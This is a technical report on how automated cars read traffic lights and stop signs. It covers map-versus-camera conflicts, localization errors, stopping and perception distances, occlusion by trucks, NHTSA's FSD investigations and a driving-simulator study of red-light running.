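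The best results on public roads come from Karlsruhe, Germany, where Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) tested the system described in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* during 230 minutes of automated driving. The safety driver never had to correct its response to a signal. In the first 10 minutes, which they checked frame by frame, the system identified the signal's state correctly 99.33 percent of the time within 120 metres of a junction. The remaining errors occurred because the system took an average of 184 milliseconds to register that a light had changed. The detailed check covered only 10 minutes, and the test did not include deliberate map errors, so the figure describes driving with a good map.

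The system's main innovation was tolerating location errors. Suppose a left-turn signal hangs 2.5 metres to the left of the signal for traffic going straight on, and errors in the car's estimated location shift the predicted positions of both signals 1.4 metres to the right. The prediction for the left-turn signal is then 1.4 metres from the correct lamp but only 1.1 metres from the wrong one. Software that picks the detection nearest the prediction would give a car turning left the colour meant for through traffic.

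Polley's software instead chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total error. The correct pairing has a total error of 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 metres, while swapping the two signals would give 1.1 + 3.9 = 5.0 metres, so the software chooses correctly in spite of the shift. But this works only if the camera detects both signals. If a truck hides the left-turn signal, the one remaining detection fits the left-turn entry in the map better than its own entry, and it is within the 2-metre limit for a match. The software also halves the weight of a detection if its arrow doesn't match the one in the map, but half the weight may still be enough for a wrong match when there is no competing detection.

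Image recognition for this approach does not need a powerful computer. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran their network on a small embedded chip at more than 25 frames a second and combined it with a prior map to find the signal for the car's own lane. Making the map, keeping it current and finding the car's position on it are the expensive parts.

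### How the map can mislead the car

The most dangerous map error is a missing sign or signal, which may occur when a town puts up a new stop sign or a road crew sets up temporary signals around roadworks. Software that searches only the parts of the image where its map predicts a sign or signal will not look where the new one is, however good its cameras are.

If the map lists a sign or signal that is no longer there, the car stops unnecessarily where drivers behind it don't expect it to, which risks a rear-end collision. If the missing control is a signal and the software treats an unseen signal as red, the car may wait indefinitely for a green light.

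A stop sign can also stay in place while its meaning changes. If the authorities turn an all-way stop into a two-way stop, a car with the old map will still stop at the right line but may then pull out in front of cross traffic. The only change on the car's own approach would be the missing "all-way" plaque, so a system that checks only whether the stop sign is still there would not detect it.

Wrong positions are harder to notice. If a crew hangs a signal two metres from where it used to be, the region of interest may miss it or take in the signal next to it. A location error of the same size would shift the region just as far, but it varies from one drive to the next, whereas a map error affects every car that uses the map, every time it passes. Repeated failures at one junction, like those at Joppa, would fit a map error.

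Even with a correct map, the car's estimate of its position may be wrong. Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, studied this in simulation with Apollo, the software in the Chinese company Baidu's driverless taxis. They put a red signal at one junction and a green one at the next, and gave the car false satellite positions. When the false position was off to one side by a certain amount, the region of interest excluded the red signal but still included the green one beyond it. The car detected the green signal and drove through the red. When the error was larger, the region contained no signal, and the car stopped because the map showed that there should be one.

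The larger error was therefore safer in this experiment, because the car could detect that a signal was missing but not that it had found the wrong one. The researchers produced the errors on purpose, but the software would respond the same way to an accidental error, such as one caused by tall buildings reflecting satellite signals. The simulated car relied on satellite positioning alone. Adding lidar makes such errors less likely, though Tang and colleagues cite work showing that a combined system can also be misled.

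An error that places the car on the wrong road on the map could be worse still. If the map shows no signals on that road, the software may not look for one.

### When the map and the camera disagree

Designers have to decide in advance what the car should do when the map shows a stop sign or signal and the camera does not, or the reverse. Each of the four simple rules they could use fails in some situations.

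| Rule | New sign, not yet in the map | Removed sign, still in the map | Sign in the map, hidden by a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map decides | Drives through | Stops needlessly | Stops |
| The camera decides | Stops | Drives on correctly | Drives through |
| Stop if either shows a sign | Stops | Stops needlessly | Stops |
| Stop only if both show a sign | Drives through | Drives on correctly | Drives through |

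The Brazilian and Karlsruhe systems follow the first rule when deciding whether a signal exists. They ignore detections that match nothing in the map, and slow down or stop if they cannot read a mapped signal. aUToLights is closer to the second rule, because it adds signals the map lacks and drops those the camera never finds.

Only the third rule avoids running the sign in all three situations. Its drawback is the needless stop, plus any stops for things the camera mistakes for a sign, such as a stop sign painted on the back of a van. Possatti and colleagues call stopping for a green light an inconvenience and driving through a red one "by far the worst" of the two errors. That ranking is fair for a single event, but frequent needless stops will cause some rear-end collisions, and in a Level 2 car they also encourage the driver to override the system with the accelerator.

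A better rule would depend on whether the camera should be able to see the sign. If the car is 20 metres from the stop line with a clear view of the corner and the camera detects no sign, the map is probably out of date. If a truck fills half the image, failing to detect the sign is only weak evidence that it is gone, and the car should keep relying on the map. To apply this rule, the software must estimate which parts of the scene are hidden.

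As part of its investigation of FSD, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in December 2025 asking what roles map data and sensors each play in locating the car and choosing its response, and what the system does when they conflict. For each crash, the agency also asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the software classified the signals and signs, whether it was right, and whether its perception "conflicted with map data".

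The answers could distinguish causes that look the same from outside the car. If a car saw a red light but assigned it to another lane because of a map entry, the timeline should show that the car identified the colour correctly but matched the light to the wrong lane. If several cars failed at one junction until its map data changed, the map would be the likely cause.

Tesla's map probably plays a different role from Baidu's. The forensic analysis in the Key Largo case showed that a Tesla's stored map can contain driving restrictions as well as routes. But Tang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Autopilot had no lidar and relied on GPS to find its position. If that position were off by several metres, the car could not tell one signal from its neighbour by projection, unless the cameras helped to correct the error. The position would still be accurate enough for the car to look up whether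 the next junction has a signal.

### Whether cars need detailed maps

The strongest argument for a detailed map is that it lets the car detect a sign its camera has missed. The benefit is large if the camera and the map fail independently. Suppose the camera misses one stop sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 1,000. A car that stops if either source shows a sign would miss one in a million.

Critics of detailed maps can reply that map and camera failures are not independent in the cases that matter most. A temporary signal at roadworks is missing from the map, and it is also likely to look unusual, stand in an odd place and be partly hidden by machinery. The camera therefore has to handle one of the hardest scenes without the map, and if it can do that, the map should add little on an ordinary street.

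*Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025) describes detailed maps as slow and expensive to produce, with steps that people still have to do by hand. A driverless taxi company can limit its service to the streets it has mapped, and its cars drive them often enough to detect changes. Tesla's customers can switch on FSD across the country, including on roads that no survey car has visited for years. A system that depends on a detailed map would be unavailable on those roads, or unsafe if it did not check the map's age.

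Supporters of maps have a good answer to the first argument. A camera that usually copes without a map will still miss some signs on ordinary streets, and across millions of cars even a tiny failure rate produces many violations. The cost argument is harder to answer for a car that can go anywhere. The self-repair in aUToLights suggests that ordinary cars could keep a map current by reporting the differences they find. But the Toronto team tested self-repair on one car at closed sites, and someone would still have to decide which reports to believe.

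The map's other main advantage is that it records which signal applies at wide junctions with many signals. A simple alternative is to obey the largest and highest signal in the image, but Polley and colleagues found that this rule failed in many cases in their own tests, for example by selecting an overhead signal instead of a closer one for the car's lane. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) also reports that such rules often fail at complex junctions, but notes that map-based methods suffer from location errors.

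Researchers are now training networks to work out from the image which signals apply to the car. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists two systems that use a single camera. One, from 2024, uses the arrows painted on the road, and the other, from 2026, predicts both the state of a signal and whether it applies to the car. But according to *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026), most methods do not directly work out which movements the signals permit. This reason for using maps is therefore getting weaker but still applies.

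A navigation map is a third option in a dispute often framed as a choice between a detailed map and none. *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* describes a system that starts with a navigation map and uses the car's cameras to add the lanes, the signs and signals, and the links between them as it drives. According to the paper, earlier attempts to build a detailed map while driving had not produced consistent and accurate results.

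Even without that reconstruction, a navigation map that only marks which junctions have signals or stop signs would let the car detect one it had missed. The map would stay correct even if a crew moved a signal to a different pole. It would not help the car choose between two signals side by side, and someone would still have to add new stop signs promptly. But it could cover every road on which a customer might use FSD, at a small fraction of the cost of a detailed survey.

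## Seeing the signal early enough to stop

A map can show that a signal is ahead, but the car still has to read the colour with a camera while it has room to brake. That sets a minimum for its perception range, the greatest distance at which a system reliably detects and reads a given kind of object. The car needs more range at higher speeds or with weaker brakes, and the range it achieves depends on the lens, image sensor, software and weather.

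### The distance needed to stop

Stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the rate of braking. The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) says road designers calculate the distance a human driver needs in much the same way, from a reaction time and the manoeuvre that follows.

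An automated vehicle's reaction time runs from when light from the signal reaches the camera to when the brakes take hold, and half a second is a reasonable allowance. Braking at 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) is firm but acceptable in everyday driving. California uses a similar rate, 10 feet per second squared, to time its yellow lights, according to Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of the state's edition of the MUTCD.

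At 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), the car covers 10 metres before it starts braking and 67 metres while braking, or 77 metres in all. The manual places the main signal faces 40 to 180 feet (12 to 55 metres) beyond the stop line, so to stop at the line, the car has to read the signal from 90 to 132 metres away.

| Speed | Stopping distance, to the line | Range needed, to the signal | Manual's minimum sight distance, to the line |
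|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26 m | 39–81 m | 66 m |
| 35 mph | 49 m | 61–104 m | 99 m |
| 45 mph | 77 m | 90–132 m | 140 m |
| 55 mph | 113 m | 125–168 m | 191 m |

Most of the stopping distance is braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. Halving the software's reaction time would save only 5 metres at 45 mph, so a faster computer would do little to make up for seeing the signal late.

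The last column shows the distance from which drivers should have a continuous view of at least two signal faces, according to the manual's guidance. At 45 mph this is 63 metres more than the software needs, or about three extra seconds. The extra distance allows for slower human reactions and a queue of cars at the light. American designers usually assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s², which gives about 110 metres at 45 mph and leaves 30 metres for the queue. On a road that follows the guidance, software therefore has enough room to stop, provided its camera can use the whole view.

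If the car first detects a red light 50 metres from the stop line at 45 mph, it has to brake at 5 m/s², which may surprise a driver close behind. At 40 metres it needs 6.7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road and more than a wet road may allow. At 30 metres it needs 10 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

The person supervising a Level 2 car has less distance to stop in than the software does. Suppose the driver realises 77 metres from the line that the car is not slowing, and takes 1.5 seconds to brake. The car travels 30 metres in that time, so the driver must then brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop at the line. The driver would probably notice later than that, because until the 77-metre point, a car that will brake normally looks the same as one that has failed to detect the light.

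### When the light turns yellow

Traffic engineers set the length of the yellow from the same stopping distance. Caltrans divides that distance by the speed to get the minimum yellow time:

*T* = *t* + *v* / (2 × *a*)

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 feet per second squared, the result at 45 mph is 4.3 seconds. A car that is exactly one stopping distance from the line when the yellow appears can either stop there or carry on at the same speed and reach the line as the light turns red. Cars further back can stop, and cars closer in can get through. (California adds a margin when it works from the posted speed limit instead of measured speeds, which raises the figure to 4.8 seconds.)

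*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) applies this reasoning to automated cars. It compares the shortest distance in which the car can stop with the longest distance from which it can still pass during the yellow. If the passing distance is longer, there is an option zone, where the car can do either. If the stopping distance is longer, there is a dilemma zone, where the car can neither stop comfortably nor get through before the red.

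At 45 mph, a car covers 86 metres during a 4.3-second yellow, which is its passing distance. Software that reacts in half a second can stop in 77 metres, leaving a 9-metre option zone where the car can either stop or pass. If the software takes 1.5 seconds to register the yellow and brake, the stopping distance grows to 97 metres, creating an 11-metre dilemma zone where the car can do neither at its normal braking rate. A car 90 metres away could still stop by braking slightly harder, at 3.4 m/s². With a three-second delay, a car that was 87 metres away when the light turned yellow would have to brake at 7.6 m/s².

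Speed can have the same effect as delay. If engineers timed the yellow for 45 mph, a vehicle travelling at 55 mph has a dilemma zone of about 7 metres, even if its software reacts in half a second.

A car that first detects the signal when it is already yellow cannot determine how long the yellow has been on. The cautious response is to assume that red is imminent and brake if possible. A car that detected the signal while it was still green can time the yellow from its start, so early detection is useful even when it does not call for braking.

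Aniculaesei and Elhajji built a separate program that checks the car's decisions at yellow lights. In simulation, the program responded within 65 milliseconds, and the car broke no signal rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. Vehicle detectors can also help. According to Caltrans, engineers typically place them well ahead of isolated signals on fast rural roads, so that the yellow is less likely to begin while a car is in the dilemma zone.

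### How many pixels a signal covers

An object's width in the image, in pixels, is its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance from the camera. The focal length in pixels is half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. For a 50-degree view, the focal length is 1,372 pixels if the image is 1,280 pixels wide and 3,105 pixels if it is 2,896 pixels wide.

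A standard American signal lens is 12 inches (0.30 metres) across, and a standard stop sign is 30 inches (0.76 metres).

| Distance | Signal lens, 1,280-pixel image | Signal lens, 2,896-pixel image | Stop sign, 1,280-pixel image | Stop sign, 2,896-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8.2 pixels | 18.6 pixels | 21 pixels | 47 pixels |
| 90 m | 4.6 pixels | 10.4 pixels | 12 pixels | 26 pixels |
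| 150 m | 2.7 pixels | 6.2 pixels | 7 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 200 m | 2.1 pixels | 4.7 pixels | 5 pixels | 12 pixels |

Annotators working on Polley and colleagues' collection of German images could usually tell a signal's state once it was 2 to 4 pixels wide, but software needs more pixels to be dependable. In *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (Müller and Dietmayer, 2018), the network's detection rate rose with the signal's width and levelled off at about ten pixels. In the table, the finer camera reaches ten pixels at about 93 metres, barely beyond the shortest range needed at 45 mph, and the coarser one does so at 41 metres. Both studies measured the whole signal housing, which is a little wider than the lens, so these distances are slight underestimates. Newer networks may also need fewer pixels.

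Stop signs are easier to see in time. They are two and a half times as wide as a signal lens, and at 77 metres a stop sign is about 14 pixels wide even in the coarser image. They also stand close to the stop line, so the car does not need the extra 12 to 55 metres of range. However, they do not emit light, so at night the camera depends on the headlights.

The ALL WAY plaque is only 6 inches high, so at 77 metres it spans under 3 pixels in the coarser image, and its letters are smaller still. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) used a sharper camera, with a focal length of 3,967 pixels, to measure distance from the lettering on number plates, which are also about 6 inches high. Its working range was about 12 metres. Reading letters takes less detail than measuring them, but the car will probably still be well into its braking before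 it can read the plaque. This does no harm, because the car has to stop with or without the plaque and needs it only to decide when to leave.

A narrower lens puts more pixels on a distant signal but can leave a near one out of the picture. For a car waiting at the line, a signal 12 metres past the line and 4 metres above the camera is 18 degrees above the horizontal. The telephoto camera on the Karlsruhe car covers 20 degrees vertically, so if it points straight ahead it covers only 10 degrees upwards. A car with only a telephoto camera could stop correctly and then be unable to detect the green. Polley's software therefore switches from the telephoto camera to a wide-angle one within 10 metres of the junction, while a third camera with a medium lens runs throughout.

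### What it costs to wait for more frames

Software seldom acts on a single image. Müller and Dietmayer point out that a small traffic light looks much like a car's rear light or a reflection in a window, and they report detection rates at 0.1 to 10 false detections per image. At ten images a second, even one per image would mean ten false detections a second. Most of these should vanish or move within the next few images, while a real signal should stay where it is.

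The car gets closer to the signal with every extra frame its system waits for. At 45 mph it travels 2 metres between images at 10 frames a second and 1 metre at 20, the rate of the Karlsruhe cameras. Fan and colleagues tested their video-based system on recordings made at 15 frames a second, or 1.3 metres per frame. At these frame rates, waiting for a second matching frame, as aUToLights does, takes only 1 to 2 metres of road.

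Longer filters take longer to register a change in the light. Wu and colleagues describe a common method that reports whichever state was most frequent in recent frames. After a change, it keeps reporting the old state until the new one fills half of its window. With a window of 20 frames at 20 frames a second, it would report green for half a second after the light had turned yellow, and at 45 mph the car would cover 10 metres in that time. A flashing light takes longer still to identify, because the software has to detect it going on and off. At about one flash a second, the car would travel roughly 20 metres during a full cycle.

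Extra frames help only if the errors in them are at least partly independent. In a report for Britain's defence laboratory on how to argue that a learning system is safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) doubt that they are. In tests of software that tracks pedestrians through video, the share of people it lost for most of their time in view was close to the share it missed in single images, which suggests that it kept missing the same people. Results for traffic lights may be more favourable. At more permissive settings, Müller and Dietmayer's network found about 95 percent of signals in at least nine-tenths of the frames in which they appeared. It never found a few of the signals, so extra frames would not have helped with those.

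### Measured ranges

aUToLights, a paper from a Toronto team, reports a maximum effective range of 64 metres for its long-range camera and 30 metres for its wide-angle camera. A range of 64 metres is enough to stop from about 36 mph if the signal is 12 metres past the stop line, but only from below 14 mph if the signal is 55 metres past it. This range may suit a student competition on closed sites, but not a suburban main road.

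With the three Karlsruhe cameras, annotators could first tell the signal's state at about 50 metres through the wide lens, 130 through the medium one and 200 through the telephoto. These distances reflect what a person can make out in the image, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a detection rate. On the road, the team measured 99.33 percent accuracy within 120 metres of the junction, which is enough distance to stop from 45 mph with some margin for most signal positions.

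Bloomfield and colleagues also reviewed the Brazilian tests by Possatti and colleagues. Their system, which was given the map position of each light, correctly identified 96 percent of red lights within 100 metres. Most of its errors were missed lights rather than confusions of red with green, and errors were far more common at long distances. The 96 percent figure therefore overstates how well the system identifies distant lights, where range matters most.

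Performance also varies by location. Without the map, the same detector scored 0.85 on German images but only 0.51 on Californian and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the score is lowered by both missed and false detections. A range measured in one country may not hold in another with different signals, streets and cameras.

In simulation, Aniculaesei and Elhajji's program detected every relevant light within 76 metres, but below 25 metres it sometimes had trouble telling the relevant signal from its neighbours. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) tested general-purpose models that answer questions about images and are small enough to run in a car. Its traffic-light questions use simulated images at 10 to 50 metres. Fifty metres is enough to stop from only about 30 mph, so even a perfect score would not show that a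 model can read a light early enough at higher speeds. Across all the benchmark's questions, the best small model was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for people.

Manufacturers quote much longer ranges. Waymo said in 2020 that the cameras on its fifth-generation vehicles could identify stop signs more than 500 metres away. For years, Tesla's website listed maximum distances of 250 metres for its narrow forward camera, 150 metres for the main one and 60 metres for the wide one. Neither company gave a detection rate with these figures. Waymo's claim is plausible for a telephoto lens, because a stop sign at 500 metres would be about 10 pixels wide in an image 2,896 pixels wide with a 25-degree view. Tesla's figures do not show what the cameras can recognise at those distances. If the main camera had the coarser image in the table, a signal lens at 150 metres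 would be less than 3 pixels wide.

### What shortens the range

Bends and crests can hide a signal until the car is close. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a building 6 metres to the inside of the car's path limits the view to about 98 metres, however good the camera is. Caltrans recommends a warning sign ahead of the signal where drivers cannot see two signal faces from the minimum sight distance. Engineers may add a beacon that flashes when an approaching driver is likely to meet a red light. A car that can read these signs can infer that a signal is ahead even without a map.

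Low sun can wash out the part of the image around the signal. It can also shine into an unlit lens and make it look lit, an effect engineers call sun phantom. Visors over the lenses reduce sun phantom, and dark backplates behind the signal improve contrast. The manual recommends backplates on roads of 45 mph or more.

A light's contrast with its background can matter as much for detection as its size in the image. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) tested a small blue lamp of the kind used on emergency vehicles. By day, detection was nearly perfect up to 20 or 30 metres and failed beyond 60. At night it stayed close to 100 percent up to 40 or 50 metres, although the lamp was no larger in the image. Traffic signals are probably also easier to detect against a dark background, though these distances do not apply to them.

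Each metre of fog blocks the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If half the light from a lamp gets through 50 metres of fog, only an eighth gets through 150 metres. The fog also adds a pale glare. Rain blurs and distorts the image. Polley and colleagues found that their detector performed far worse in rain. Existing collections of training images included little rain, and the team added 2,776 rainy images to its own.

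A camera can record a working LED signal as dark. Some LED lamps pulse on and off at twice the frequency of the mains, or 120 times a second in the United States, which is too fast for people to notice. A lamp that is lit for half of each cycle is dark for about 4 milliseconds at a time, and in bright daylight a camera's exposure may be shorter than that. Checking several frames may not help. At 20 frames a second, the lamp pulses exactly six times between images, so if one image falls in the dark phase, the next ones may too. A longer exposure solves this but lets in more daylight and blurs movement, so carmakers use sensors designed to handle flicker.

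### NHTSA's low-visibility investigation of FSD

A car can compensate for a shorter range by slowing down or handing control to the driver, but only if it detects that its view has worsened. On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, to investigate whether FSD can do this. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

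NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, counts nine crashes, one fatal and another that caused an injury. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has worsened and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

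The documents do not mention a missed red light or stop sign. These failures also do not establish how far away a signal can be detected, since a lit lamp may be visible through haze that hides a grey car. But the failure to warn still matters for signals, because software that does not detect that glare has blinded its camera may not slow the vehicle.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a method of "direct photon counting" that removes the effect of glare.

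The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently. NHTSA raises concerns about both the original detection software and the update in the document that opened the engineering analysis. It plans to examine how well the update detects poor visibility and whether its warnings give drivers enough time, and to analyse six more recent incidents.

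## When a truck hides the signal or the sign

A truck can completely block a camera's view of a signal, while fog and glare weaken it. The signal then appears only when the car is close enough to it for the camera to see over the truck's roof or past its side. That distance depends on heights, widths and the gap between the two vehicles.

### Seeing over the truck

Imagine a straight line that starts at the camera, touches the top rear edge of the truck and carries on down the road, rising as it goes. Beyond the truck, the camera can see only what is above this line. If the camera is at height *h*, the truck's roof is at height *H* and the gap between them is *g*, the line rises by (*H* − *h*) / *g* for every metre of road. It reaches the height of the signal, *S*, at a distance of

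*D* = *g* × (*S* − *h*) / (*H* − *h*)

The truck hides an overhead signal straight ahead for as long as the signal is further away than *D*.

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road, a tractor-trailer is 4.1 metres tall and a signal is at 5.5 metres, the formula gives *D* = *g* × 4.1 / 2.7, so the signal comes into view at about 1.52 times the gap. At 45 mph, a 2-second gap is 40 metres, and the signal appears 61 metres away. The car needs 77 metres to stop with normal braking, so the signal would appear too late even if it hung directly over the stop line.

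Most American signals hang further past the stop line. If this one is 25 metres past it, the car is only 36 metres from the line when the signal comes into view, and it has to brake at 7.8 m/s², which a wet road may not allow. A person supervising a Level 2 system has no better view than the camera. If that person takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, the car has already covered 30 of the 36 metres.

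To brake normally at 45 mph, the car has to read the signal from 102.5 metres away, which is the stopping distance of 77.5 metres plus the 25 metres from the stop line to the signal. The gap to the truck must then be 102.5 / 1.52, or about 67 metres, which is 3.4 seconds. This time gap changes little with speed, from 3.0 seconds at 25 mph to 3.7 at 55 mph. It changes more with the signal's position, and at 45 mph it is 2.9 seconds if the signal is 12 metres beyond the line and 4.3 seconds if it is 55 metres beyond.

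Each row of the table changes one thing in the 45 mph example, with the signal still 25 metres beyond the line.

| Change | Where the signal appears, with a 2-second gap | Gap needed for normal braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 m | 67 m (3.4 s) |
| Camera on the car's roof, at 2 m | 67 m | 62 m (3.1 s) |
| Signal at 6.4 m | 75 m | 55 m (2.8 s) |
| High-roofed van, 2.8 m tall, instead of the truck | 118 m | 35 m (1.7 s) |
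| Signal on a pole 4 m to the right | 124 m | 33 m (1.7 s) |

In the last row, the camera views the signal past the truck's side instead of over its roof. A truck 2.6 metres wide extends 1.3 metres to the right of a camera directly behind its centre, so a signal 4 metres to the right comes into view when its distance from the camera is 4 / 1.3, or about three, times the gap to the truck. Raising the signal by almost a metre helps much less than adding one at the roadside.

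A blocked view does little harm if the truck stops, because the car then stops behind it. The danger is that the truck goes through and the car follows. Suppose the truck is 20 metres long and its front reaches the stop line 3 seconds before the car does. If the light turns red during those 3 seconds, the truck can cross before the red but the car cannot. With a 90-second signal cycle, this would happen on about one approach in 30, if truck drivers always went through when they could beat the red. Some would stop instead, which lowers the figure, and others would run the red, which raises it.

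### Trucks alongside, crossing or parked

The manual says drivers should see at least two signal faces, which helps behind a truck. If a second face for the same movement hangs over the next lane, 3.6 metres to the side, a camera following the truck at a 2-second gap can see that face from 111 metres away. That is just enough distance to stop from 45 mph. A second truck in the next lane could block this view too.

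A truck straight ahead seldom hides a roadside stop sign for long. If the sign is 4 metres to the right and close to the stop line, a following gap of 25 metres (1.3 seconds) is enough at 45 mph to see it in time. The truck also has to stop for the sign.

A truck in the next lane is worse. Suppose the car is in the left of two lanes and a 20-metre truck is in the right lane, with its rear 10 metres ahead of the car's camera. If the stop sign is 7.6 metres to the right of the car's path and the two vehicles stay the same distance apart, the truck hides the sign from when the car is 99 metres away until it is 16 metres away. That stretch includes nearly all of the road where the car should be braking.

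A vehicle alongside can also hide another vehicle that is running a red light. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) cites a crash that Waymo reported, in which another vehicle ran a red light and hit the side of a Waymo car. A vehicle in the adjacent lane had blocked the Waymo car's view. The paper recreates a similar scene in a simulator, where the automated car has the right of way but would collide with the other vehicle if it set off, even if it had read its own signal correctly.

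A truck crossing the junction blocks the view for a shorter time. If a car is waiting at the line and the signal is 25 metres beyond it, a 4.1-metre-high truck hides the signal when it passes within about 16 metres of the camera. At 5 metres per second, a 20-metre-long truck takes 4 seconds to pass. At 20 frames per second, aUToLights' 15-frame memory would last only 0.75 seconds. A longer memory creates another risk, because the light may change from green to red while the truck hides it.

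A parked truck can hide a stop sign no matter how far the car stays behind the vehicle in front. Suppose the truck's street side is 2 metres to the right of the camera's path, the sign is 5 metres to the right, and the truck's front is 10 metres short of the sign. The camera first sees the sign from 10 × 5 / (5 − 2), or about 17 metres away. A car travelling at 25 mph would have to brake at 5.5 m/s² to stop in time. Normal braking would be enough only if the truck were parked at least about 16 metres short of the sign. American traffic codes commonly forbid parking within 30 feet (9 metres) of a stop sign, so a legally parked truck could still hide one until the car is too close to brake normally.

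A map helps most when the truck hiding the stop sign is parked, because the car then gets no warning from the truck. A moving truck may brake for the sign, which gives the car a reason to slow down.

### What better sensors can and cannot do

Neither higher resolution nor a telephoto lens can reveal a signal behind a truck if the camera stays in the same place, because the truck blocks the direct path of light from the signal to the lens.

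Resolution matters once the signal comes into view. At 61 metres, a signal lens is about 15 pixels wide in the finer of the two images in the earlier table and about 7 in the coarser one. If the software needs about ten pixels to read the light reliably, the coarser camera adds a further delay.

The table shows a small gain from mounting the camera on the roof. Placing it 0.8 metres to the right of the car's centre would put it only half a metre inside the line of the truck's right side, so it could see the roadside signal from up to 6.4 times the gap away, instead of about three times. This sideways move would not help it see an overhead signal above the middle of the lane.

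Lidar uses light too, so the truck blocks its pulses. Radar can sometimes detect the vehicle in front of the truck, because some of its waves bounce off the road and pass under the trailer. That may give early warning of braking ahead, but radar can't detect the colour of the signal.

Lidar is more useful for measuring the truck. If it supplies the truck's distance, height and width, and a prior map gives the signal's position, the software can calculate whether the truck blocks the view of the signal. With a camera, the software can test whether the signal's predicted position in the image falls on the truck. Either check would help determine whether to rely on the map or the camera when they conflict. A navigation map that records only that the junction has a signal would not support these checks, because they require the signal's position.

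### How people drive behind large vehicles

Trucks can also block a human driver's view of a signal. *行政复议决定书* (临沂市人民政府, 2024), a decision by the city government of Linyi in eastern China, concerns a driver whom a traffic camera recorded following a box truck through a red light. He asked the city to cancel the penalty, arguing that he had kept a legal distance but the long truck had blocked his view. The police replied that the photographs and video proved the violation and that he had broken the law deliberately.

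The most direct experiment is in *The Use of the UCF Driving Simulator* (Harb, 2005), from the University of Central Florida. Harb tested 60 people, in three groups of 20, in a simulator built around a car on a moving base. Each group had 12 men and 8 women. Eight people in each group were aged 18 to 25, and the rest were 25 to 55.

One group of drivers followed a car, and another followed a school bus. The third also followed a school bus, but had an additional signal on a pole at the right of the road. The FHWA had suggested this remedy, according to *Larger Size Vehicles (LSVs) Contribution to Red Light Running* (Harb, Radwan and Yan, 2007). Each person drove only one version because a pilot study of a related scenario had shown that driving one version affected the results of the next.

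The bus turned slowly so that the driver would end up close behind it, on a road with a 35 mph limit and no room to overtake. As they approached the next junction, the light turned yellow and the vehicle in front drove through. The light was set to turn red after 3.5 seconds.

| Result | Behind a car | Behind a bus | Behind a bus, with the added signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the red light | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
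| Average speed before the yellow | 34.0 mph | 35.0 mph | 32.6 mph |
| Average distance to the vehicle ahead | 47 m | 57 m | 77 m |
| Average delay before braking* | 2.02 s | 3.45 s | 3.79 s |
| Average braking rate* | 2.3 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |

*Only drivers who stopped.

All ten people who ran the light behind the bus said they saw the light too late to stop. The two who ran it behind a car had seen it and decided to continue. In the group with the added signal, 70 percent noticed that signal before the overhead one, and the rest noticed both at the same time.

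Harb found that both differences in red-light running were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.006 for the bus versus the car and 0.047 for the added signal. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.014 and 0.10. The effect of the bus therefore looks reliable, but the benefit of the added signal is less certain than the drop from ten violations to four suggests. The geometry does support a benefit, since a roadside signal should be visible much earlier.

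The braking figures may understate the bus's effect because they leave out the people it affected most, the ten drivers who saw the light too late and did not stop. Among drivers who did stop, those behind the bus braked no harder than those behind a car. They took 1.4 seconds longer to brake, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073).

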